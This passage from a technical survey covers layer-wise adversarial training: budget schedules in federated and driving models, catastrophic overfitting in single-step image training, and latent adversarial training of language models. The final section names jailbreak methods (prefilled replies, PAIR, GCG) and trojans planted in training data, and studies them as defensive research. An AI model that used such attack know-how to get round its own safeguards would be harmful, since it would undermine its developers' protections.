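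The target is also questionable. Tang and colleagues' own results show that the ratio can change considerably as a network grows, although they argue that adding one more module shouldn't change it much. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.23 for the small network and 1.40 for the large one. On Caltech-256, the ratios were 1.90 and 2.62. The first target also comes from a very small network, which on Caltech-256 is one convolution with a linear classifier for 256 classes.

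Each module's final ratio becomes the centre of the next module's band, so small changes in the ratio can add up. With seven modules, the server compares ratios six times, and if each stage ends 5% above the last, the final ratio is $1.05^6\approx1.34$ times the first. A ratio of 1.38 would become 1.85, which at 80% clean accuracy means a robust accuracy of 43% instead of 58%. The server would never have raised $\alpha$, because every stage ended inside its band. Comparing every module with the first one would prevent this, but the whole network would then have to keep the ratio of its first few layers.

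Measurement error can also trigger changes in $\alpha$. With 1,000 validation images and a true robust accuracy of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, or 6% of the value. That is wider than the 5% band, so $\alpha$ could go up or down by chance. A larger validation set or an average over several rounds would reduce this error. A change of 0.1 is also large at the start, when raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the budget by a third.

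These weaknesses concern the choice of signal, so the server could keep the measured movement and replace the ratio. For instance, it could look for the highest robust accuracy that keeps clean accuracy above a stated minimum. The designer would then choose the balance between the two explicitly, whereas FedProphet takes it from the first module. Some single-step methods go further and learn each layer's step size by gradient descent.

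### Driving systems: fixed budgets and changing loss weights

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the inputs of several modules at once. "Adaptive" refers to the weight of each module's loss, which changes during training while the budgets stay fixed.

They worked with two systems that turn sensor data into a planned path. The first, UniAD, has five modules, which track other road users, map the road, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied and plan the car's path. The method adds one perturbation to the camera images and four to the features passed between modules. It computes all five with five steps of PGD to raise the system's total loss. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.8 for the images and 0.1 for each of the other four perturbations. The second system, VAD, is not divided so clearly into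 modules. There, the method perturbs four internal representations with a budget of 0.1 each.

The weights respond to how quickly each module's loss is falling. Every 100 batches, the program divides each module's latest recorded loss by the one before, which gives a ratio $R_j$ for module $j$. With $N$ modules, the new weight is

$$W_j\leftarrow 0.2\,W_j+0.8\,\frac{N\,e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}},\qquad u_j=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

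where $\bar R$ is the average ratio and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the ratios. A module whose loss falls more slowly than the others gets a larger weight. This keeps one task from improving at the expense of the rest, but it doesn't change how far an attack may move any module's features.

In UniAD the weights hardly changed. They all started at 1, and by the end the weight was 1.023 for planning, 1.009 for tracking and 0.981 for mapping. The published formula would produce much larger changes, because it divides by the standard deviation, which rescales even tiny differences between the ratios to the same spread. With five evenly spaced ratios, one update would move the weights from 1 to values between 0.32 and 2.29. The actual program probably scales or averages the changes in some further way.

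Planning is measured by the average distance in metres between the planned and the correct path over the next three seconds, so lower is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their method with four kinds of adversarial training on the images alone. The table shows the results for attacks on the images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. The third column gives the best result from those four methods in each row.

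| System and attack | Ordinary training | Best input method | Module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, none | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| UniAD, FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| UniAD, PGD | 2.43 | 1.99 | 1.72 |
| UniAD, AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| VAD, none | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| VAD, FGSM | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| VAD, PGD | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| VAD, AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

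On UniAD, module-wise training reduced the error under PGD and AutoAttack more than any input method did, and it raised the error on unaltered images less. It did worse than all four input methods under FGSM, the weakest attack. Compared with ordinary training, it still added 20 cm to UniAD's error on unaltered images and 35 cm to VAD's.

The VAD figures are harder to interpret. After module-wise training, VAD's planning error was 1.08 metres on unaltered images and 0.89 metres under PGD. Since the error was lower under attack, this is a poor test of planning. The attack may have raised the losses of other tasks instead, or the two figures may come from different conditions. The UniAD results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

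Changing the weights contributed little. Without this change, the error under PGD rose from 1.23 to 1.31 metres, and the losses took about 8,000 batches to level off instead of 6,000. The main comparison gives 1.72 metres for the full method under what appears to be the same attack, so the 8 cm gain isn't directly comparable with the table. Perturbing the modules made a larger difference. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained UniAD 20 times for each choice of places to perturb. Perturbing all five gave the best defence. Of the single places, the connection from tracking to motion forecasting helped most.

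They also varied one budget at a time, keeping the others at their usual values. The next table gives UniAD's planning error under PGD. The image budgets were eight times those in the column headings.

| Perturbed place | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.17 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.03 |
| Tracking to motion | 2.11 | 1.92 | 1.72 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| Mapping to motion | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
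| Motion to occupancy | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Motion to planning | 2.13 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.02 |

At every place, both smaller and larger budgets gave worse results, which is direct evidence that the size of a feature perturbation matters. An internal budget of 0.4 lost most of the benefit over no perturbation at that place, and for the connection from motion to occupancy it gave a worse result than no perturbation. But these experiments support choosing fixed budgets carefully as much as adjusting them during training. Nobody compared the best fixed values with values that changed during training.

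The sweep shows why an automatic rule would be useful. One epoch of adversarial training for UniAD takes a day on eight large graphics processors, and each network trains for three epochs. Running the 21 settings in the table one after another would therefore take about nine weeks. Testing every combination of the five values at the five places would require 3,125 runs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also attacked the features inside the systems, with a budget of 0.2 at each module. When they aimed all the perturbations at the planned path, UniAD's error was 5.97 metres with ordinary training and 2.48 metres with their method. VAD's error fell from 1.95 metres to 1.59. These are large improvements against an attacker who can alter data inside the car's software. An attacker who can only change what the cameras record might be unable to cause these changes to the features.

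Tests in the driving simulator CARLA, where each decision affects what the system sees next, used camera-image perturbations prepared in advance. VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 under attack and recovered to 35.4 with module-wise training, according to the table (the text gives 26.9). UniAD's score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9 under attack and recovered to 38.9 with the same training.

### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

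Later methods use parts of the same approach, often for other purposes. DecVFAL, from *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* (Man and colleagues, 2025), divides the computation among modules mainly to save time. It is for federated learning in which the participants hold different features of the same examples. The modules compute their gradients in parallel, using slightly delayed information, so none has to wait for the others. Man and colleagues report training three to ten times as fast, with competitive robustness.

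Federated methods can also change the balance between clean and robust accuracy without changing a budget. *Sylva* starts with adversarial fine-tuning on each device, then selects layers in a second phase of training to improve accuracy on unaltered data. Hossain, Fime and Imteaj (2026), in *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt*, weight the robust part of the loss. On four image datasets, raising the weight gradually increased robust accuracy and slightly reduced clean accuracy. A single weight is easier to tune than a budget for each module, but it can't correct a perturbation that is too large at one layer and too small at another.

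*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) adjusts budgets during training, but at the input and for each example. It ranks examples by the network's confidence and assigns budgets by rank instead of using a uniform 8/255. It also adjusts the training labels according to the network's current accuracy on the batch. The method is closer to the adaptive radii of Balaji and colleagues than to FedProphet.

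*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (August 2026) uses separate feature budgets but doesn't adjust them during training. Its classifier reads two blocks of features, one for a piece of text in isolation and one for the text in context. Because the blocks may have different scales, each gets its own budget, equal to 25% of its average absolute feature value. The program computes these averages once, over 24,665 training examples. Training updates only the classifier, not the layers that produce the features, so the scale of the features can't drift. This removes one reason to keep changing the budget. The scale can't drift in FedProphet either once the earlier modules are finished, so FedProphet's remaining reason to change the budget is to balance clean and robust accuracy.

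## Layer-wise perturbations against the collapse of single-step training

Perturbing features can keep single-step training stable, although Tang and colleagues found with FedProphet that too large a feature budget can make training diverge. Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation than training with PGD-10, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. SLAT and APART perturb inner layers to prevent this. SLAT uses one fixed step size at every chosen layer, while APART learns a separate step size for each block.

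### How the collapse looks

Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that it was more likely when the attack took too large a step or started from the original image instead of a random point, and with some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network still classified FGSM examples correctly, so the training loss did not reveal the collapse. A weak multi-step attack with three PGD steps of 2/255 did not reveal it either, as accuracy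 under that attack rose to 86%.

The rise in clean accuracy makes a collapsed network easy to mistake for a good one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 at 16/255 with FGSM from a random start. At its most robust, the network had 54.7% clean accuracy and 26.0% accuracy under PGD-10. By the end of training, it had 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10. Someone who tested it only with FGSM would conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness had almost disappeared.

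Whether training collapses depends largely on the size of the budget. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the end of training. N-FGSM is a version of FGSM that starts from stronger random noise.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
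|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.3 / 0.0 | 79.9 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 0.0 | 65.5 / 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.1 / 42.9 | 79.5 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 80.4 / 44.2 | 71.4 / 30.3 | 62.9 / 18.6 | 27.7 / 0.0 |
| PGD-10 | 80.9 / 46.4 | 72.0 / 33.1 | 67.6 / 22.0 | 35.3 / 10.9 |

A random start prevented collapse at 8/255 but not at 12/255, and the stronger noise failed at 32/255. The perturbation size at which training collapses also depends on the data and the length of training. On CIFAR-100, FGSM with a random start collapsed even at 8/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

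### Why one gradient step stops working

FGSM relies on a nearly linear loss within the budget. Suppose instead that the loss along the attack's direction is

$$\ell(t)=0.1+t-\tfrac{t^2}{8}$$

where $t$ is the size of the change in pixel levels. At $t=0$ the loss rises by 1 per level, so a straight line would put it at 8.1 for a change of eight levels. The true value there is 0.1, the same as for the unaltered image. FGSM jumps to $t=8$ and trains the network on an example that is already easy. PGD with steps of 2 moves to $t=2$ and then to $t=4$, where the slope is zero and the loss is 2.1. A network with this loss curve withstands the largest allowed change but fails at half that size.

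Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore tried to keep the loss nearly linear within the budget. Their method, GradAlign, trains the network to have similar input gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy. It prevented the collapse but is slow because it requires differentiating through a gradient. Pan's measurements fit their explanation. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell.

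Lin and colleagues looked for the layers where this distortion begins. They added random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how sharply the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first and ended up the most distorted. The largest singular values of their weight matrices nearly tripled.

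Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from a network that had already collapsed. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights had almost no effect, and removing large ones from layers 14 to 17 had much less effect than removing them from the first five. They conclude that the large early weights form a "pseudo-robust shortcut", which protects against FGSM but not against other attacks. The fall in FGSM accuracy is good evidence that these weights support the shortcut, but the small recovery under PGD is weaker evidence that the shortcut suppresses real robustness.

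Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), perturbs the weights instead of the features. It moves each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by a distance proportional to the weights' length and to

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.3$ and 17 layers, the second layer gets 35% of the first layer's value and the last gets 0.6%. Adding LAP to FGSM with a random start raised robust accuracy at 12/255 from zero to 26.0% and increased training time by about 7%. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse, while perturbing all layers equally greatly reduced clean accuracy. The method still needs a well-chosen size. Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002 for a budget of 8/255 and to 0.3, 150 times as large, for 32/255.

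Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. In their collapsed networks, accuracy on FGSM versions of the training images was at least as high as on the unaltered images. They prevented the collapse by penalising weights far from their layer's average. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered images helped only briefly.

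Other recent work links the collapse to different measurements. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few input values, and replaces the sign step with a step based on another norm.

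These accounts can all be true, because they describe the loss surface, the weights and the features of the same failing network. A successful remedy doesn't prove the explanation behind it, since smoothing the loss, perturbing weights and penalising large weights all prevent the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding random noise to the images prevents it too.

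### SLAT: the same step at several layers

SLAT, short for single-step latent adversarial training, is the method of Park and Lee. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The program passes the clean images through the network and back, which gives the gradient of the loss at the image and at each chosen layer.
2. At each of these places $k$, it forms the perturbation $\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L})$.
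3. It passes the images through again, adding every perturbation as the signal reaches its layer, and updates the weights on the resulting loss.

At the last hidden layer, the perturbations add up to roughly $\sum_k J_k\delta_k$, where $J_k$ again stands for the effect of the layers in between. Multiplying this sum by the gradient at the last hidden layer gives the rise in the loss. By the chain rule, that gradient times $J_k$ is the gradient at place $k$, so

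$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{perturbed}}\approx\mathcal{L}+\sum_k \eta_k\,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}\mathcal{L}\big\|_1$$

If a layer's gradient is $(0.5,-0.2)$ and $\eta_k=0.1$, the perturbation is $(0.1,-0.1)$ and the loss rises by $0.05+0.02=0.07$. Training on perturbed features therefore acts like a penalty on large feature gradients, with weight $\eta_k$ at place $k$.

Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients also make the loss more nearly linear. They approximate the loss's matrix of second derivatives by $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient, so a small gradient implies little curvature. This approximation can fail, as it does at the top of the curve in the example above, where the gradient is zero but the second derivative is $-1/4$. The argument therefore motivates the method but doesn't prove that it makes the loss more linear. Their plots do support the claim, showing an almost straight loss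 within the budget after SLAT training and a strongly curved one after FGSM training.

They also found that the gradients at the perturbed layers were smaller than with other methods. Rescaling the features could explain part of this at the inner layers, but it can't shrink the gradient at the image.

The main experiments used a WideResNet-28-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a step of 8/255 at the image and two early layers. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with minutes of training in brackets.

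| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4 / 0.0 (101) | 62.0 / 0.0 (100) | 36.5 / 6.6 (780) |
| SLAT | 85.9 / 44.6 (105) | 59.6 / 23.0 (102) | 48.8 / 16.4 (786) |
| GradAlign | 82.9 / 46.2 (298) | 58.6 / 24.1 (241) | 48.7 / 18.3 (2,032) |
| PGD, seven steps | 84.9 / 48.7 (383) | 59.6 / 26.0 (392) | 48.9 / 18.8 (3,098) |

Training with SLAT took about as long as with FGSM and avoided the collapse on all three datasets. Compared with seven-step PGD, SLAT took about a quarter of the time, and its robust accuracy was 2.4 to 4.0 points lower. Its clean accuracy was a point higher on CIFAR-10 and practically the same on the other two datasets.

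The stability came from the inner perturbations. When the FGSM step was reduced by 10% without them, robust accuracy under PGD was only 3.1%. But they worked only at some layers. In the next table, every network was also trained on perturbed images, and the layers are the ends of four successive stages.

| Perturbed stages | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 85.9 | 44.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
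| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 81.4 | 43.6 |

The network collapsed with perturbations only in the later stages, just as it did with none. Perturbing the later stages as well as the early ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by one point. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that the distortion starts in the early layers. Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results from a deeper layer, but they had no collapse to prevent because multi-step training had already made their starting network robust.

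The experiment changed where the perturbation was applied but kept the step at 8/255, which may have been the wrong size for the features of stages 3 and 4. Park and Lee varied the step from 60% to 100% of 8/255 and found high robust accuracy at the top of the range. They report no larger steps, and after preliminary tests they judged separate values for each layer unnecessary. All their networks trained at input budgets no larger than 8/255, so SLAT's stability at larger budgets is unknown. Lin and colleagues found methods that were stable at 8/255 but collapsed at 12/255.

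Single-step training can also be reliable, and match strong multi-step training, without feature perturbations. Pan lists AutoAttack results for 21 methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not for SLAT, APART or LAP. NuAT and LIET, single-step methods that perturb the image and penalise differences between the network's outputs, reached 50.1% and 50.0%. Ordinary multi-step PGD training reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with averaged weights. SLAT's 44.6% comes from a larger network with a different training recipe, so it isn't directly comparable with these results.

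### APART: a learned step for each block

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, blame the collapse on weak perturbations. They define the attack's shortfall as

$$\mathcal{G}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x+\delta_{\mathrm{train}})$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the perturbation that training actually uses. A weight update can lower the training loss by making the network more robust, or by making its gradients a poor guide for the attack. The second route increases $\mathcal{G}$, and nothing in ordinary adversarial training pushes it back down.

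An 18-layer network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 44.36% under 20 steps of PGD after epoch 20 and 0% after epoch 21. To measure the strength of its perturbations independently, they were applied to a second network, trained separately with PGD-10. The perturbations from the first network grew stronger in the early epochs, then became no more harmful than random noise at epoch 21.

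The timing doesn't show which came first, since a network with distorted gradients would also produce poor perturbations. Li and colleagues therefore let FGSM learn its step size and a starting perturbation for each image, both by gradient ascent on the loss, and this greatly reduced the collapse. They apply the same explanation to PGD-10 training, where robust accuracy fell from 47.4% at epoch 30 to 31.7% at epoch 200. That slow decline may have a different main cause, because networks trained against a strong attack can also overfit their training images.

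APART extends the learned step to the inside of the network. A residual block adds a correction $F_i(x_i)$ to its input $x_i$. APART perturbs only the input to the correction:

$$x_i + F_i(x_i+\delta_i),\qquad \delta_i=\alpha_i\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the block's input and $\alpha_i$ the block's own step size. The program makes two passes for each batch.

1. It adds the stored starting perturbation to each image, computes the loss, and works backwards to obtain the gradient at the image and at every block.
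2. It applies all the perturbations together and computes the loss and gradients again.
3. It updates the weights to lower this loss, and the step sizes and starting perturbations to raise it.

Storing the starting perturbations takes about as much memory as the dataset. To save time, Li and colleagues ignore the way $g_i$ itself depends on earlier choices. If $\hat g_i$ is the gradient with respect to $\delta_i$ in the second pass, the step size then changes, up to a constant in the penalty, by

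$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i+\mu\,\big(\hat g_i\cdot g_i-\lambda\alpha_i\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a learning rate. If the two gradients agree, a longer step would raise the loss further, so $\alpha_i$ tends to grow. If they point in opposite directions, the step has gone past the peak and $\alpha_i$ shrinks. In the earlier example, the slope at $t=8$ is $-1$, so gradient ascent would shorten the step and bring the attack closer to the weak point at 4.

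Larger perturbations usually raise the loss, so ascent without the penalty would keep enlarging them. With the penalty, the step size settles where $\alpha_i=\hat g_i\cdot g_i/\lambda$. The designer no longer chooses a size for each block, but $\lambda$ still sets the overall scale. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 400 for the CIFAR datasets and 5,000 for ImageNet.

They compared APART with PGD-10 on two networks for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

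| Network and training | Clean | Robust | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ResNet18, PGD-10 | 82.05 | 47.43 | 133 |
| Pre-ResNet18, APART | 82.45 | 49.30 | 29 |
| WideResNet34-10, PGD-10 | 86.43 | 47.12 | 680 |
| WideResNet34-10, APART | 84.75 | 51.10 | 162 |

On the smaller network, APART had slightly better clean and robust accuracy than PGD-10 and was 4.6 times as fast. On the larger one, it gained 4.0 points of robust accuracy, lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and was 4.2 times as fast. The PGD-10 baseline looks weak there, since the larger network was no more robust than the smaller one. ATTA-10, which reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, reached 54.3% robust accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy on the larger network, but took as long as PGD-10.

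Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. In Park and Lee's experiments, replacing a strong PGD test with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points for SLAT and 3.0 points for PGD training. APART's lead on the smaller network is only 1.9 points, so a harder test could change the ranking.

Removing the perturbations inside the network lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 46.4% and raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.3%. Removing the learned starting perturbations lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points according to the table, but by 2.0 according to the text. The inner perturbations thus contributed most of the robustness gain but lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues did not compare learned step sizes with fixed ones at the same blocks, so we can't conclude from this experiment that learning the sizes helped.

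The first layer had the largest learned step size. The step sizes at the first two layers shrank after epoch 10, while those at deeper layers grew throughout training, much as FedProphet's budgets rise from a small starting value. Fixed step sizes could not reproduce this pattern. However, the learned values don't directly show which layer received the strongest attack, because each step size multiplies a gradient whose scale depends on the layer.

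Other methods adjust only the step applied to the input image. *SORA* (2026) describes two of them: one chooses the step by reinforcement learning, and the other sets it for each image according to how well the starting noise aligns with the gradient.

### Why learned noise shrinks to zero

APART raises the loss when it updates its step sizes. If a program instead lowers the loss with respect to the size of a perturbation, the perturbation tends to disappear. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, met this problem with random noise. Their method adds noise $\theta z$ to each feature after a convolution, where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\theta$ a learned size. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

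$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(h+\theta z)\big]\approx\mathcal{L}(h)+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\theta^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that feature. Wherever $\kappa$ is positive, gradient descent reduces $\theta$ towards zero. Jeddi and colleagues report that an ordinary loss has this effect, and that the noise in an earlier method, parametric noise injection, also faded during training, even though that method trained on PGD examples.

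They therefore set a minimum for $\theta$ and add the term $-\gamma\sqrt{\theta}/\tau$ to the loss, where $\tau$ grows slowly with the number of epochs. This term rewards larger noise, most strongly when the noise is small. In the approximation above, the two effects balance at

$$\theta=\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2\tau\kappa}\Big)^{2/3}$$

Features to which the loss is more sensitive get less noise, while $\gamma$ sets the overall level, as $\lambda$ does in APART. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise sizes.

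The classification loss is still useful for setting the noise sizes. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Learn2Perturb reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 56.1% robust accuracy under seven-step PGD. When only the added term changed the noise sizes, it reached 82.5% and 53.3%. PGD training without noise gave 85.5% and 43.9%.

Learn2Perturb trains on multi-step PGD examples, so it isn't a remedy for single-step collapse. It also keeps adding noise when the network classifies images after training, which makes attacks harder to run and robustness harder to measure. When Jeddi and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 80 random draws, robust accuracy fell from 56.1% to 53.3%. Under the C&W attack, it fell from 83.6% to 34.8% as they required more confident errors from the attack. They report no AutoAttack results.

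### Measuring robustness while training

The training loss alone isn't enough to choose the size of a perturbation, because minimising the loss pushes the size towards zero and maximising it usually pushes the size towards the largest value available. Fixing the nominal size doesn't guarantee a strong attack either, since weight updates can make the attack ineffective without visibly changing the loss.

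Pan found that the training loss can change little even when robustness collapses. During FGSM training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy under PGD-10.

An occasional multi-step attack can detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues checked PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that switches to PGD for a few batches after each collapse, which repeatedly restored the network's robustness. Pan's method returns to the averaged weights if PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With these resets, none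 of four CIFAR-10 runs using a stronger single-step method collapsed, compared with two of four without them. Average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% with the resets.

The timing of the reset matters. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one of these runs reset an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training because the averaged weights drift too far. Pan also saw a run that kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images but lost all robustness on the test images.

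These checks can stop a collapse, but they don't determine how large the perturbation at each layer should be. A designer using SLAT or APART still has to choose $\eta_k$ or $\lambda$ by comparing the clean and robust accuracy of trained networks.

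## Choosing the layer and the budget in language models

An image classifier can train on altered pixels, so perturbing its inner features is optional. Language models have a stronger reason to perturb them, because text is discrete. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Gradients show how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly, but the moved embedding would almost never match another token.

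An attack on the text itself therefore has to search among tokens. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{51}$ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt. Gradients can narrow the search, but the attack still has to run the model on many candidates. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of forward and backward passes that different defences needed. R2D2, which trains a model on prompts found by such a search, needed 6,558 times as many as refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. Training on perturbed embeddings and inner features needed nine times as many as refusal training.

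Some methods perturb only the embeddings. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical paper, *Understanding and improving continuous LLM adversarial training via in-context learning theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), as a justification for such training. It needs one because the usual perturbations are small, and it isn't obvious that they should protect a model against changed words. If the embeddings of two words were 1 apart, for example, the radius of 0.05 that He and colleagues used would cover a twentieth of the distance.

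Since a limited change to the text can produce only a finite set of feature changes, nearly every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ ball is unreachable. For image classifiers, unreachable perturbations looked mainly like a drawback. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, see them as the main advantage of the method. They want to protect a model against failures that its developers haven't found, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses) and trojans (hidden responses that someone has planted in the training data). They don't expect an attacker to have access to the inner features, but perturbing those features may trigger such a failure even when nobody knows the text that would.

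### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

Casper and colleagues use the feature objective given at the start, with an attack that raises the loss on desirable text. They perturb the residual stream, a list of features that the model keeps for each token and that every layer adds its output to. They also clip each perturbed feature to the range of the unperturbed features in the same batch. Unlike the radius, this range scales with the features.

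They tried different layers and chose relatively early ones, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. In the classifier, perturbing the chosen layer improved the area under the trade-off curve only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. In Llama-2, training on perturbed features made the model forget undesirable text at least as well as training on perturbed embeddings. It removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on the other. Every method, including random perturbation, strengthened a trojan in some runs instead of removing it.

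An attack that only raises the loss doesn't use what developers know about the behaviour they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore aim the perturbation at a particular bad answer. For a prompt $x$ with a desired reply $y$ and an undesired reply $\tilde y$, the attack looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(g_l(h_l(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The model then trains to give $y$ despite this perturbation. If $x$ is a harmful request, the attack pushes the features towards a compliant answer, and training pushes the model back towards a refusal. The attack changes only the features of the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the training step use different replies.

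Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. They settled on four layers spaced evenly through the model, each with its own $\ell_2$ limit, and chose the size of the limit by trying different values. For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

Training only on refusals would teach a model to refuse everything, so the loss also has to preserve ordinary performance. With Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated between adversarial training and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. With Llama 3, they penalised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on such conversations, and this generally worked better.

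*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines both kinds of protection in a defence against leaks of private information:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{toward}}+\mathcal L_{\text{away}}+\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first loss rewards a safe answer without a perturbation. The second penalises the leak under the worst perturbation that the attack finds, but ignores any token whose probability is already below about 0.7%, so that training doesn't keep changing the model to suppress tokens it would hardly ever produce. The last two losses preserve normal answers to harmless prompts. Their weights affect the balance between robustness and ordinary performance even at a fixed radius, so a sweep over radii alone covers only part of the trade-offs.

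### What takes the place of clean accuracy

Chatbots have no single measure equivalent to clean accuracy, so researchers usually measure general ability with standard tests and separately check whether the model still answers harmless requests. The next table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-instruct, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores the quality of replies. The last four rows give the success rates of four kinds of attack, where lower is better.

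| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Prefilled replies | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Rewritten requests (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Optimised tokens (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
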